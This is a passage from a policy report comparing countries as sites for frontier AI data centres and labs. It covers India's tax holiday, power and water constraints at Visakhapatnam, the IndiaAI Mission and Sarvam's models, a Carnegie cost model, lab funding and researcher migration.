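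In August the government introduced a bill to make the exemption easier to get. Companies and data centres would no longer need individual approval, and leased sites would qualify, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had worried that officials would use the approvals to impose unrelated conditions on investment.

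### Solar power and the evening shortage

A one-gigawatt campus would use only about a third of one percent of the electricity India generates. At ordinary industrial rates, it would pay roughly 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or $490m a year, slightly less than in the United States.

The difficulty is supplying power after sunset. India added more than 35 GW of solar panels in 2025, and at midday some regions have more power than their lines can carry. In Rajasthan, a desert state in the north-west, grid operators have had to switch off about 4 GW of finished solar and wind capacity at such times. After sunset the panels produce nothing, while people turn on lights and air conditioners at home. Coal plants, which generate around 70 percent of the country's electricity, then have to supply most of the difference. India also has more than 20 GW of gas plants, but they rarely run because imported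 gas is expensive. The price of gas also makes on-site turbines less attractive than in Texas or Alberta.

A developer could buy its own solar panels and batteries. To supply the campus's average load of 700 MW, it would need about 3 GW of panels and 10.5 GWh of batteries, enough to cover 15 hours. At $500 per kilowatt for the panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, they would cost about $3bn, a tenth of the price of the campus. They could power the campus on most days in the dry season, but during the monsoon it would still depend on the grid, and so mostly on coal.

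The best solar land is in the west and north-west, far from Visakhapatnam. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a researcher who says a power line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months to build, and that disputes over land "routinely add years". A 2021 Supreme Court order to bury power lines in the habitat of the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird, also delayed connections to solar farms in Rajasthan until the court relaxed it in 2024.

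State governments handle land for data centres. Under a 2013 law, a state that forces owners to sell for a private company's project needs the consent of 80 percent of the affected families and a study of the social effects. States often acquire land for an industrial park instead and lease it to companies, which is faster but causes resentment. The protests at Visakhapatnam are partly about land, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says $15 Billion Visakhapatnam AI Data Centre Will Use Air Cooling*.

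Even after buying a site in Mumbai, the American operator Colt needed six years to open a 100 MW data centre there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second among the ten countries they rank.

### Water, heat and the dispute at Visakhapatnam

Visakhapatnam has 2.5 million people and already rations water. The government says the city gets 410 million litres a day and needs 480 million. A one-gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation would consume another 21 million, increasing the shortfall by 30 percent.

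Google says it chose air cooling for this reason. Alexander Smith, who runs its infrastructure in the region, told AFP that a water assessment had found pressure on the local watershed (The New Indian Express, *Power, water, jobs*, 2026). *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (The New Indian Express, 2026) cites unnamed sources who put freshwater use across three sites below the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, about 2.5 million litres, but did not say over what period. The city's shortfall reaches that volume in less than an hour if the figure is annual, but if it is daily, the sites would take as much water as 17,000 people use at home.

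Green Visakha, a local group opposed to the project, reasonably asks why the state promised "guaranteed" water for 20 years to a site that supposedly needs very little. The state government says the data centres will not use water meant for villages or homes, or water from the nearby reservoir. It could settle much of the argument by publishing the volume it has guaranteed.

Another group has sued in the state's high court over the reservoir and over noise near a wildlife sanctuary 860 metres away. The Human Rights Forum has three cases before India's environmental court. By October activists wanted a moratorium on new data centres throughout Andhra Pradesh. Reuters saw construction continuing in August, but a court order could still delay the opening.

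Air cooling is harder in Visakhapatnam than in Alberta or Finland because summer days are hot and nights stay warm. A peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2 would reduce the number of accelerators a one-gigawatt campus could power by about 60,000. Newer equipment reduces this loss. Nvidia designed its Rubin systems to accept cooling liquid as warm as 45°C, which a radiator can supply on most Indian days without a chiller. The added cost of a hot climate over a data centre's life is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at $60m for a 100 MW site worth about $10bn.

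Dry cooling also does not reduce the water that power stations use. Indian rules allow newer inland coal plants to use up to three litres per kilowatt-hour. If such plants supplied 70 percent of the campus's electricity, they could use almost 13 billion litres a year, more than the 7.7 billion the campus itself would evaporate with cooling towers. Some coal stations near Visakhapatnam use seawater, so part of this demand for fresh water would fall on other regions or not arise at all.

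The older data-centre cities are also short of water. Official assessments class groundwater in Chennai and urban Bengaluru as over-exploited, meaning people pump out more each year than rain replaces. Chennai's main reservoirs ran almost dry in 2019, and about half of Bengaluru's public wells failed in early 2024. A developer that drilled its own wells in either city would compete for water with households that have no piped supply.

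Treated sewage is a better source of water. Chennai has two plants that each clean up to 45 million litres a day to a standard industry can use, so either could supply twice what a gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation would need. Few other Indian cities have similar plants. According to an official survey published in 2021, India's towns and cities treated only 28 percent of their sewage.

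On the coast, companies can cool data centres with desalinated seawater, as Reliance will at Meta's Jamnagar site. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so supplying a one-gigawatt campus would take less than half a percent of its electricity. The salty waste water can harm marine life near the outlet, but this approach doesn't use up drinking water and avoids most of the extra electricity that dry cooling needs.

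### The IndiaAI Mission's accelerators

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for domestic AI, has a budget of ₹103.7bn, about $1.1bn at ₹95 to the dollar. Private companies bid to supply accelerators, and the government subsidises the hours that start-ups and researchers use on them rather than buying the accelerators itself.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first bidding round brought in 18,693 accelerators, including 12,896 H100s. Later rounds took the total past 38,000. Even if every one matched an H100, Colossus 2 would have nearly 40 times as much computing power. More than a dozen companies own the Indian accelerators. The average price after three rounds was about ₹115 ($1.20) an hour, and an H100 cost around ₹140 ($1.50), which is cheap by world standards.

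Yet an official told the newspaper, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." By August the government had approved 9.3 million accelerator-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The machines from the first round could supply those hours in three weeks. The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to rent spare capacity to foreign customers at commercial prices. It will also buy five years of use of a further 10,000 accelerators in advance. At the average price that would cost about ₹50bn, almost half the Mission's original budget.

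The low uptake suggests that a shortage of chips is not India's only problem. A frontier lab would use all 38,000 chips at once, but India has few companies with the money and staff to run experiments on that scale.

### Sarvam and the other developers

The government has chosen 20 proposals for domestic models. The best-known developer is Sarvam AI, in Bengaluru, which released the weights of a 105-billion-parameter model in early 2026. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained the 105B model from scratch in India on 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

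That was a small run. The model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 7 × 10^23 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is more than a hundred times higher. NVIDIA says Sarvam's training ran on over 4,096 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could finish the main run in about five days.

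Sarvam's own tests put the model ahead of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B in several areas, including one test of long tasks with tools. However, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger Sarvam model a score of 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120B and 23 for the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, both of similar size. The Sarvam model completed 1.5 percent of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. The outside index is the better guide to general ability because Sarvam chose its own comparisons.

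In November Sarvam released an upgrade of its 105B model. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheapest models, so Sarvam has caught up with a product for customers who care most about price. That may be the right market in India, and Sarvam's model can run on a single graphics card.

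Local developers have a clear advantage in Indian languages. Most models split Indian scripts into many more tokens than English, which makes answers slower and costlier. Chariot, another of the first four teams the government chose, mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that this method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's on Indian text. Chariot has published the method, so foreign labs could copy it.

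Sarvam was raising $300m at a valuation of $1.5bn in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. Anthropic spends $300m on compute in three days. Sarvam also rents out access to other developers' open models, including Chinese ones, and critics have asked why a company with public support should do this. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than the company. They argue that India has picked champions without creating the industry around them, and the unused accelerators support their view.

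### Engineers who train in India and leave

India trains far more good engineers than its AI companies employ. The Indian Institutes of Technology, its most selective engineering colleges, admit about 18,000 undergraduates a year. The economists Prithwiraj Choudhury, Ina Ganguli and Patrick Gaulé followed people who took the entrance exam in 2010. Within about eight years, 36 percent of the 1,000 highest scorers had moved abroad, including 62 percent of the top 100. Most of those who left went first to American graduate schools.

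The loss is greater in AI research. The think tank MacroPolo found that only about a fifth of leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the transformer paper's eight authors, took their first degrees in India and did that work at Google in California.

Researchers who stay in India often work for foreign companies. Google and Microsoft have had research groups in Bengaluru for years, and Anthropic opened an office there in 2026. These groups could give an American lab hundreds of capable researchers quickly. They also compete with Sarvam for staff, and they pay more and have better computers.

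### Moving, growing or housing a lab in India

An American lab is very unlikely to move to India. The US government would have the same powers to stop the move as it would for one to Canada or Europe, and more reason to use them, because India is not a treaty ally and buys weapons and oil from Russia. India's engineers and huge number of users are good reasons to open a large office there, which a lab can do without moving.

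Growing a frontier lab also looks out of reach this decade. Sarvam plans a model with more than a trillion parameters, and it could probably train one. If 50 billion parameters were active and the company used 20 trillion tokens, training would take about six weeks on 4,096 H100s, but it would use only a seventeenth of the computation that California's threshold for frontier models requires. Sarvam would then need money for years of experiments, and neither investors nor the government has offered more than a small fraction of it.

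India is a strong candidate to house a lab's computers. Google's site could start in 2028 and plausibly reach a gigawatt by 2029 or 2030 if the courts do not stop it. A second developer starting now would more likely reach a gigawatt in the early 2030s, and its first obstacles would be land and transmission lines. American officials may worry about Jamnagar, which is within range of Pakistani missiles and drones. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025.

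The Indian government would also have some leverage over a lab it hosted. It banned TikTok in 2020, when the app had around 200 million Indian users, so a threat to block a foreign company's service would be believable. But using that threat against Google would discourage the other investors India is trying to attract with its tax holiday.

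## Building time and capital compared across countries

A one-gigawatt site could plausibly be running by about 2030 in India or Alberta, while one near Seoul might have to wait until the late 2030s. Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Delay matters less to a country that wants to develop its own lab, because the lab would first have to raise tens of billions of dollars.

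### How the Carnegie model works

The comparison uses a hypothetical 100 MW data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which a hyperscaler owns and pays for out of its own profits. It covers ten countries: the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Canada, India, South Korea, Australia and three EU members (Finland, France and Germany). It does not include Japan or Taiwan.

The estimate for each country starts with 12 years of projected revenue, costs and taxes. It adds a final value for the business, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Because money that arrives later is worth less, future amounts are discounted by 6 percent a year after inflation, roughly the cost of capital for the big technology companies. The total is the site's "life cycle value", about $10bn in the United States.

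This revenue estimate assumes a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour and customers use 70 percent of the available hours. A 100 MW site can power about 40,000 of these chips, so it would take in around $200m a month at first. The estimate also assumes that the rent falls as better chips appear and that the owner replaces every chip after four years.

That rent is a generous assumption. At Epoch AI's average cost, the site would need about $3.2bn of capital, which equals only 16 months of revenue at the opening price. The $10 figure is based on public offers for short rentals, the cheapest of which was $10.50 in May 2026. The paper acknowledges that large customers on long contracts pay less.

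The estimates of building time average two approaches, in which the owner either runs gas turbines on the site until the grid connection arrives or waits for the grid. In the United States, the estimated time until the first chips run is 18 months with turbines and 30 months without, for an average of 24. The average is 22 months in the Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. In every country, the site needs another year to reach full capacity.

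The Emirates rank first, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. The leading countries are so close that the United States would drop to fifth if its projects took a year longer. The Emirates' lead also does not account for the war with Iran. In the paper's scenario for a long war, the Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

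### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate how much value the American site would lose if one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Lost value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877m |
| Opens a year late | $543m |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441m |
| No state tax incentives | $338m |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on | $172m |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60m |

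The paper puts the cost of a year's delay at about $550m, or 5.5 percent of the site's value. Most of that comes from discounting, because the owner still collects the revenue and pays the bills, but a year later. At a 6 percent discount rate, $10bn received a year from now is worth about $570m less than $10bn today. Electricity takes less than 5 percent of revenue in the paper's main case, so even doubling its price would cost the owner less than a year's delay.

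Some owners would lose more. A developer that pays 10 percent for capital would lose about 9 percent of the site's value. If the chips had already arrived, they would spend a quarter of their four-year life in storage, wasting roughly another $540m. A lab that gets its computers a year late may also release a weaker model and lose customers to rivals. The paper describes this last effect, but a model based on chip rents cannot estimate its cost.

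Most of these costs grow in proportion to the site's size, so a year's delay would cost a one-gigawatt campus about $5.4bn. Germany is 18 months slower than the United States, which would cost such a campus almost $9bn. Its more expensive electricity adds about $400m a year, or $3.4bn over 12 years at the same discount rate. The German government would therefore help a developer much more by speeding up the connection than by making power cheaper.

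Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise energy or give tax breaks for an industry that is already profitable. They would rather have developers pay for their place in the grid queue. People in the industry told them that two-thirds of data-centre requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. They also cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the American and EU grids could take about 110 GW of new data centres if these sites could cut their demand 1 percent of the time. A lab could do this fairly easily by pausing some of its training.

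### How far to trust the ranking

The authors call their building times "subjective estimates" and have moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. Even the American figures involve judgement. In a sample of 20 projects, sites with their own power took 13 months on average and sites on the grid took 25, and the authors added five months to each to be cautious. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India relies mainly on two data centres built by one company, Colt.

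The model also starts counting only once a project has its permits and has settled how it will get power. It includes the wait for a grid connection but not the years a developer may spend looking for a grid operator willing to offer one. This makes Canada look faster than it is, because Alberta has already allocated all 1,200 MW of its grid access and Quebec rations power. The model estimates how quickly one approved site would open, so it is a poor guide to how many gigawatts a country could supply.

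The most important simplification is that the site earns the same revenue in every country. A 5 percent rise in revenue increases the site's value by 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirates' lead over the United States. In the paper's comparison of cloud prices for an older generation of chips, most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher. If a Korean site could charge that much for all its work, the extra revenue would easily outweigh the effect of the slow grid.

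The Berlin think tank interface considers European demand for very large clusters "far less certain" than American demand because Europe has so few frontier labs. This uncertainty is a problem for a site that depends on European customers, but an American lab could fill a site in Finland with its own work.

India may deserve a higher ranking. The authors applied the normal corporate tax rate to its site because the new tax holiday was not yet in force. They estimate that the holiday could save a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, which in an optimistic case would lift India above the United States.

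Japan would probably rank near the bottom if the site were in Tokyo, where a large user can wait five to ten years for a grid connection. In Taiwan a dedicated line takes about two years, but the risk of a blockade would matter more to an investor than the building time.

### The price of a competitive lab

A company that only rents out chips can make money soon after its data centre opens, but a new lab has to pay for chips and researchers for years before it has many customers. Anthropic's recent accounts give a rough idea of the cost.

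Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, less than a third of its compute spending went on serving customers. If that share has held, compute for other purposes, mostly research, costs at least $27bn a year. Staff cost nearly $1.3m each, including shares.

Suppose a new lab starts in 2027 with 2,000 people, rents as much research compute as Anthropic does now, and earns nothing in its first year, $5bn in its second and $15bn in its third. That would be extremely fast growth, since Mistral hoped to reach only €1bn a year in its fourth year. Serving its customers would take about a fifth of the revenue, as it seems to at Anthropic. The table shows the lab's three-year cost if its research compute stays level, and if its spending on research compute doubles every year while its staff grows to 4,000.

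| Three-year total | Research compute stays level | Research compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $80bn | $187bn |
| Compute for customers | $4bn | $4bn |
| Staff | $8bn | $12bn |
| Less revenue | –$20bn | –$20bn |
| Losses for investors or the state to cover | $72bn | $183bn |

The lower total averages $24bn a year, a little more than OpenAI's operating loss of almost $21bn in 2025. That would pay for a strong start but wouldn't keep a lab at the frontier, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, faster than even the lab in the right-hand column would grow.

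The lab could probably find machines to rent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But Epoch AI expects the leading labs' share to grow a lot within a few years, so a newcomer would increasingly have to bid against them. Owning a campus would be cheaper in the long run, but the lab's backers would have to pay at least two years before the lab trained anything.

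### Where each country could find the money

The next table compares the main sources of money in each place. The figures are rounded and mostly date from 2024 or 2025. The government spending totals are not strictly comparable, because Britain's includes local councils and the EU's excludes spending by its member states.

| Candidate | Venture capital per year | Pension and sovereign funds | Stock market value | Government spending per year |
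|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $6bn | $1.6tn (eight largest public pension funds) | $4tn | $420bn (federal) |
| European Union | $40bn | $3tn, over half of it Dutch | $12tn | $220bn (EU budget only) |
| Britain | $20bn | $3tn | $4tn | $1.8tn |
| Japan | $5bn | $1.6tn (state pension fund) | $7tn | $760bn |
| South Korea | $9bn | $1tn (state pension fund) | $3tn | $540bn |
| Taiwan | $2bn | $200bn | $3tn | $90bn |
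| India | $14bn | $450bn | $5tn | $560bn |

Venture capital is too small to fund a frontier lab almost everywhere. The cheaper lab would need $24bn a year, more than all start-ups together raise in any of these places except the EU, where it would take three-fifths of the total. Cohere and Mistral have raised record sums for their countries, but each round would fund such a lab for only a few months.

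Pension funds have enough money, but their managers have to spread risk. The cheaper lab would take 4.5 percent of what Canada's eight largest funds own, which would be an imprudent bet on one company that expects to lose money for years. Leicht nevertheless wants pension and sovereign wealth funds to act as anchor investors, whose early commitments encourage others to join. He argues that such funds have earned poor returns because they own too little technology. That seems doubtful for a fund that tracks world share prices, since American technology companies are among its largest holdings. His plan is more realistic if the funds buy data centres leased long-term to established labs, because they would start collecting rent soon after the data centres open.

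Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to even bigger pools of capital. Europe's listed companies, including those outside the EU, are worth about $18tn, and Norway's sovereign fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. But a stock market's value mostly reflects shares that already exist, so it is a poor guide to how much new money a company could raise there. Companies that listed in London in 2024 raised less than £1bn in total, while new listings in India raised about $20bn. Norway's fund could buy shares in a listed lab, but its rules mostly bar it from investing in private start-ups.

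Some governments could afford a lab if they made it a priority. A lab would take about 1.3 percent of Britain's public spending, 6 percent of Canada's federal budget and more than a quarter of Taiwan's budget. No government in these countries plans to spend on that scale. Japan may give Noetra $6.2bn over five years, which is among the largest public commitments to a single developer in these countries.

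So far, governments have backed infrastructure more often than models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classes 59 percent of the government-backed projects it covers as infrastructure and 32 percent as models. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

SoftBank shows that a private investor outside America can raise this much. It has put $64.6bn into OpenAI, almost enough to cover the cheaper lab's losses. But OpenAI already had customers and leading models, so investing the same sum in a Japanese start-up would be much riskier. American technology companies will spend about $670bn on computing this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and much of that comes from profits that no company in the candidate countries can match.

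### Whether far less would do

Cohere's three founders think a lab can compete for much less money. They published an essay on who gets to build frontier AI with their October funding announcement. Dina covered the announcement under a headline quoting "frontier fatalism", the belief that only a few giants can build leading models.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, believes the country in second place in AI, behind the United States, should be a democracy, French Tech Journal reports. After the June order against Anthropic, Gomez (2026) proposed three tests in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* of whether a country controls the AI it uses. The country should be able to adapt the model and decide when to update it, prevent outsiders from accessing its data, and keep running the system if the supplier's services stop.

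A country could pass all three tests with a model well below the frontier. Cohere has bet on smaller, custom models for businesses instead of "do-everything" frontier models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. If Cohere succeeds, it will show that a useful AI company can cost far less than $72bn, but that would not put Canada in second place.

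Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that a frontier model can be cheap to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outsiders have usually overestimated the training compute. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak performance. At $1.50 to $4 an hour, that costs $100m to $280m, which Cohere could afford several times over.

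But Anthropic spends that much on compute every one to three days. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms because they have to run many experiments, most of which fail. A newcomer could pay for the final training run, but it would first need to know what to train. It could pay for its own experiments, hire people who already know the methods, or wait for the methods to spread.

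Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their compute. If several labs regularly did so and gave the exact share used for experiments, governments could estimate the cost of a new lab much more accurately.

A lab can save a lot of money by staying behind the frontier. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a lab two years behind would need an eighth of the compute first used to reach that level. It could also use distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers.

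Copying a method costs a follower much less than discovering it costs a leader. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at only $5.6m, excluding earlier research and test runs. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or conversations in Silicon Valley.

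Chinese labs have stayed closest to the American labs despite having far fewer chips. China had 14 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, less than a fifth of the American share. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

China still has far more computing than any of the candidates. The EU had less than 5 percent of the world total, and Fortune (2026) reports that the United States and China together hold 90 percent. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

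The founders of Cohere are right that a country does not need $72bn to have a capable lab of its own. Mistral is about a year behind the frontier with a small fraction of that money. For a few billion dollars a year, a government could probably keep a lab one or two years behind the frontier, and the country's ministries and hospitals would still have a model to use if Washington cut off access to American ones.

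Such a lab would struggle to cover its costs, however, because customers who want the best model would go to the leaders and many others could download a Chinese model for free. It might also fall further behind, since the leading labs use their own models to speed up research. A government may still find the subsidy worthwhile as insurance against another June order, but if it wants a large share of the industry's profits, it would have to pay close to the full price.

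### Sharing the cost among democracies

The full cost looks more manageable if several countries share it. Pension funds in Canada, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together hold about $10tn (see the table above). The cheaper lab would cost 0.7 percent of that, and the more expensive one less than 2 percent.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a loose coalition of democracies. Allies would add electricity, sites and capital, and spreading the data centres over more countries might reduce local opposition. Members would approve each other's investments faster, pool money in shared funds and perhaps get easier access to American chips. The coalition would help allies host American labs, but it would offer little protection against the American government and could not have stopped the June order.

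The group Leicht has in mind, built around Canada and Europe, would have more independence, but he doubts that some of America's closest allies would risk joining a plan that Washington might see as hostile. Egan, writing from the standpoint of American security, would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. She names Britain and Australia as frontier partners and would offer most other countries computing below the frontier. Under her plan, Japan or France might contribute money without getting a site that trains leading models.

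If several countries fund a frontier lab together, most of them will not get the campus, because the lab will want its machines close together. The EU avoided this problem by spreading its gigafactories over several countries, but each will be too small for a leading lab.

The tax on a site is relatively easy to share because it is small compared with the cost of the site. Alberta expects about C$250m ($180m) a year from Meta's campus, while a fully equipped one-gigawatt campus costs around $32bn. The host could keep this revenue in return for its land and power, and the partners could divide the computing capacity in proportion to what each had paid. A new lab would owe little corporate tax for years because it would be losing money. Once it made a profit, the country where it was legally based could collect a great deal, so the partners would need to agree on a split before they invested.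 Leicht proposes special channels for distributing this tax.

Countries that only house American labs have a different tax problem, because they can outbid one another with tax breaks, as India has begun to do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a joint agreement could prevent a race to the bottom. India would have little reason to sign one while its tax exemption offsets its slower construction.

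Control is harder to divide than money. Only the host's police can enter the site, and only its government can order the power cut off. A treaty could guarantee the other partners access, but in a crisis they would depend on the host to honour it. They could reduce this risk by keeping copies of the models at home, along with enough computers to run them.

Partners could also take a long time to choose a site. In December 2003 the partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, could not decide between France and Japan. They settled on France in June 2005, after Japan secured a generous share of the contracts and staff posts, and its own research facilities. The record for computing capacity at a single AI site grows about sixfold in 18 months, so partners who argued for that long would end up with a campus about a sixth of the size they needed.

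## Where the researchers are and whether they would move

A coalition that agreed on a site would still have to staff the lab. Hundreds of thousands of people worldwide publish AI research. Far fewer engineers can keep tens of thousands of accelerators working on a single training run, and perhaps a few hundred people have recently helped make the main decisions behind a leading model. A country can therefore have many good researchers and hardly anyone who has trained a frontier model, though politicians tend to call all these people "AI talent".

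### Who publishes where

The widest recent count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China by their visible work, such as papers, datasets and new models. The table gives the 2025 totals for most of the candidate countries. The number with a doctorate is an estimate based on each country's share of doctorate holders.

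| Country | AI authors and inventors | With a doctorate | Net arrivals per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 92,600 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | 9,300 | –16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 12,500 | –2.4 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 17,600 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 11,500 | –7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | 7,700 | +0.1 |
| Spain | 9,170 | 3,600 | +2.6 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 2,200 | 0.0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 2,500 | –1.8 |
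| Finland | 4,380 | 1,600 | –1.1 |

Counting four more EU members in the survey (the Netherlands, Italy, Sweden and Denmark), the candidates have about 249,000 of these people, more than the United States. Canada and Finland also have more per head than the United States. Britain has fewer of them than either Germany or India, but more with doctorates. The survey gives no figure for Taiwan.

Some of the totals look too low. Japan has about 20 times as many people as Singapore but slightly fewer AI authors and inventors in this data, probably because the count leaves out engineers at companies that publish little.

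The frontier labs have the same problem. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Over the same period they came to dominate model building, and they produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The Zeki data are therefore a fair guide to how many people a new lab could train, but they poorly reflect how many already know the job.

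Citations are a rough guide to quality. In 2024, researchers in the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 64 in 2021, and researchers in China contributed to 41. Britain had nine, Germany eight, Canada five and India four. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each.

The Zeki totals show where people are now but not where they grew up or studied. The best-known source for that is MacroPolo's older study of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of authors in 2022, 42 percent worked in the United States but only 18 percent had taken their first degree there, so America's lead depended heavily on immigrants. For China, the figures were 28 percent and 47 percent.

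Most of those immigrants have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. A country hoping to attract experienced people from American labs should expect most to refuse.

### Fewer people are moving

America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, presumably of monthly gains, which would mean the annual gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 300.

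Stanford HAI says the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. But its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall may come from more people leaving. The latest year may also look worse than it was, because someone who moved late in 2025 might not have published from their new address yet.

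No candidate country gained much from America's decline. Britain's net gain was about 60 people a year, and the eight EU countries in the data roughly broke even. Canada lost about 85. India lost about 200, the largest outflow in the survey, although according to the AI Index, as quoted by ThePrint, the country is "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". Many researchers who would once have gone to America seem to have stayed where they were.

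Figures for other fields look similar. In June, the consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that moves between countries by people with doctorates had fallen 19 percent, more than for any other group it follows. A larger share of those who still move are going to continental Europe, and a smaller share to English-speaking destinations.

Surveys of intentions had suggested something much more dramatic. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers in American science whether they were considering leaving the country, and 75 percent of more than 1,600 respondents said yes. People worried about their jobs are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move is much easier than making one, which can mean selling a house and finding work for a spouse.

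### American visas and research money

American policy has given researchers more reasons to work elsewhere. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B work visas for people applying from abroad. His administration also cancelled more than a thousand National Science Foundation grants and proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut.

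These measures hurt universities much more than frontier labs. The visa fee is about 8 percent of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year, so the company would readily pay it for someone it wanted. The fee is more than a university pays a junior researcher in a year. Foreign students already in America can also usually switch to a work visa without paying the fee.

Over time the effect will reach the labs too, because they recruit from the universities. A student who would have gone to Stanford may now choose Toronto, Zürich or Paris. That student would finish a doctorate in the early 2030s, about when a gigawatt campus could open in most of these countries. This gives the candidate countries an opportunity, though American labs can still recruit those graduates by opening an office nearby.

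### What the recruitment schemes offer

The European Union launched its "Choose Europe" programme in May 2025 with €500m for 2025 to 2027. An established scientist who moves to Europe can apply to the European Research Council for up to €4.5m over five years, with €2.5m as a normal grant and up to €2m for starting a laboratory. That is about $1m a year for a whole research group, less than Anthropic spends on its average employee.

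Applications for the EU's main fellowships for recent doctorate holders rose 65 percent in 2025, to 17,058. But the fellowships cover every field, many applicants already live in Europe, and an application is only a first step.

National schemes are smaller. Aix-Marseille University in southern France received nearly 300 applications for about 20 places for scientists who felt threatened in America. The first eight arrived in June 2025. Britain set aside £54m to attract 60 to 80 researchers and their teams across several fields. Canada's C$1.7bn is much larger, but it too has to cover all of science.

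At this scale the schemes mostly strengthen universities. A professor who has lost an American grant might gladly accept an offer, but an engineer with shares in Anthropic would have to give up a fortune for a job with less computing power. The net flows above give little sign that many have done so.

### Pay and shares

The gap in pay is enormous. The table gives rough estimates of what a senior AI engineer earns at a large local company, excluding shares:

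| City | Local pay per year | US$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | C$200,000–300,000 | 145,000–215,000 |
| Paris | €90,000–150,000 | 105,000–170,000 |
| London | £120,000–200,000 | 160,000–270,000 |
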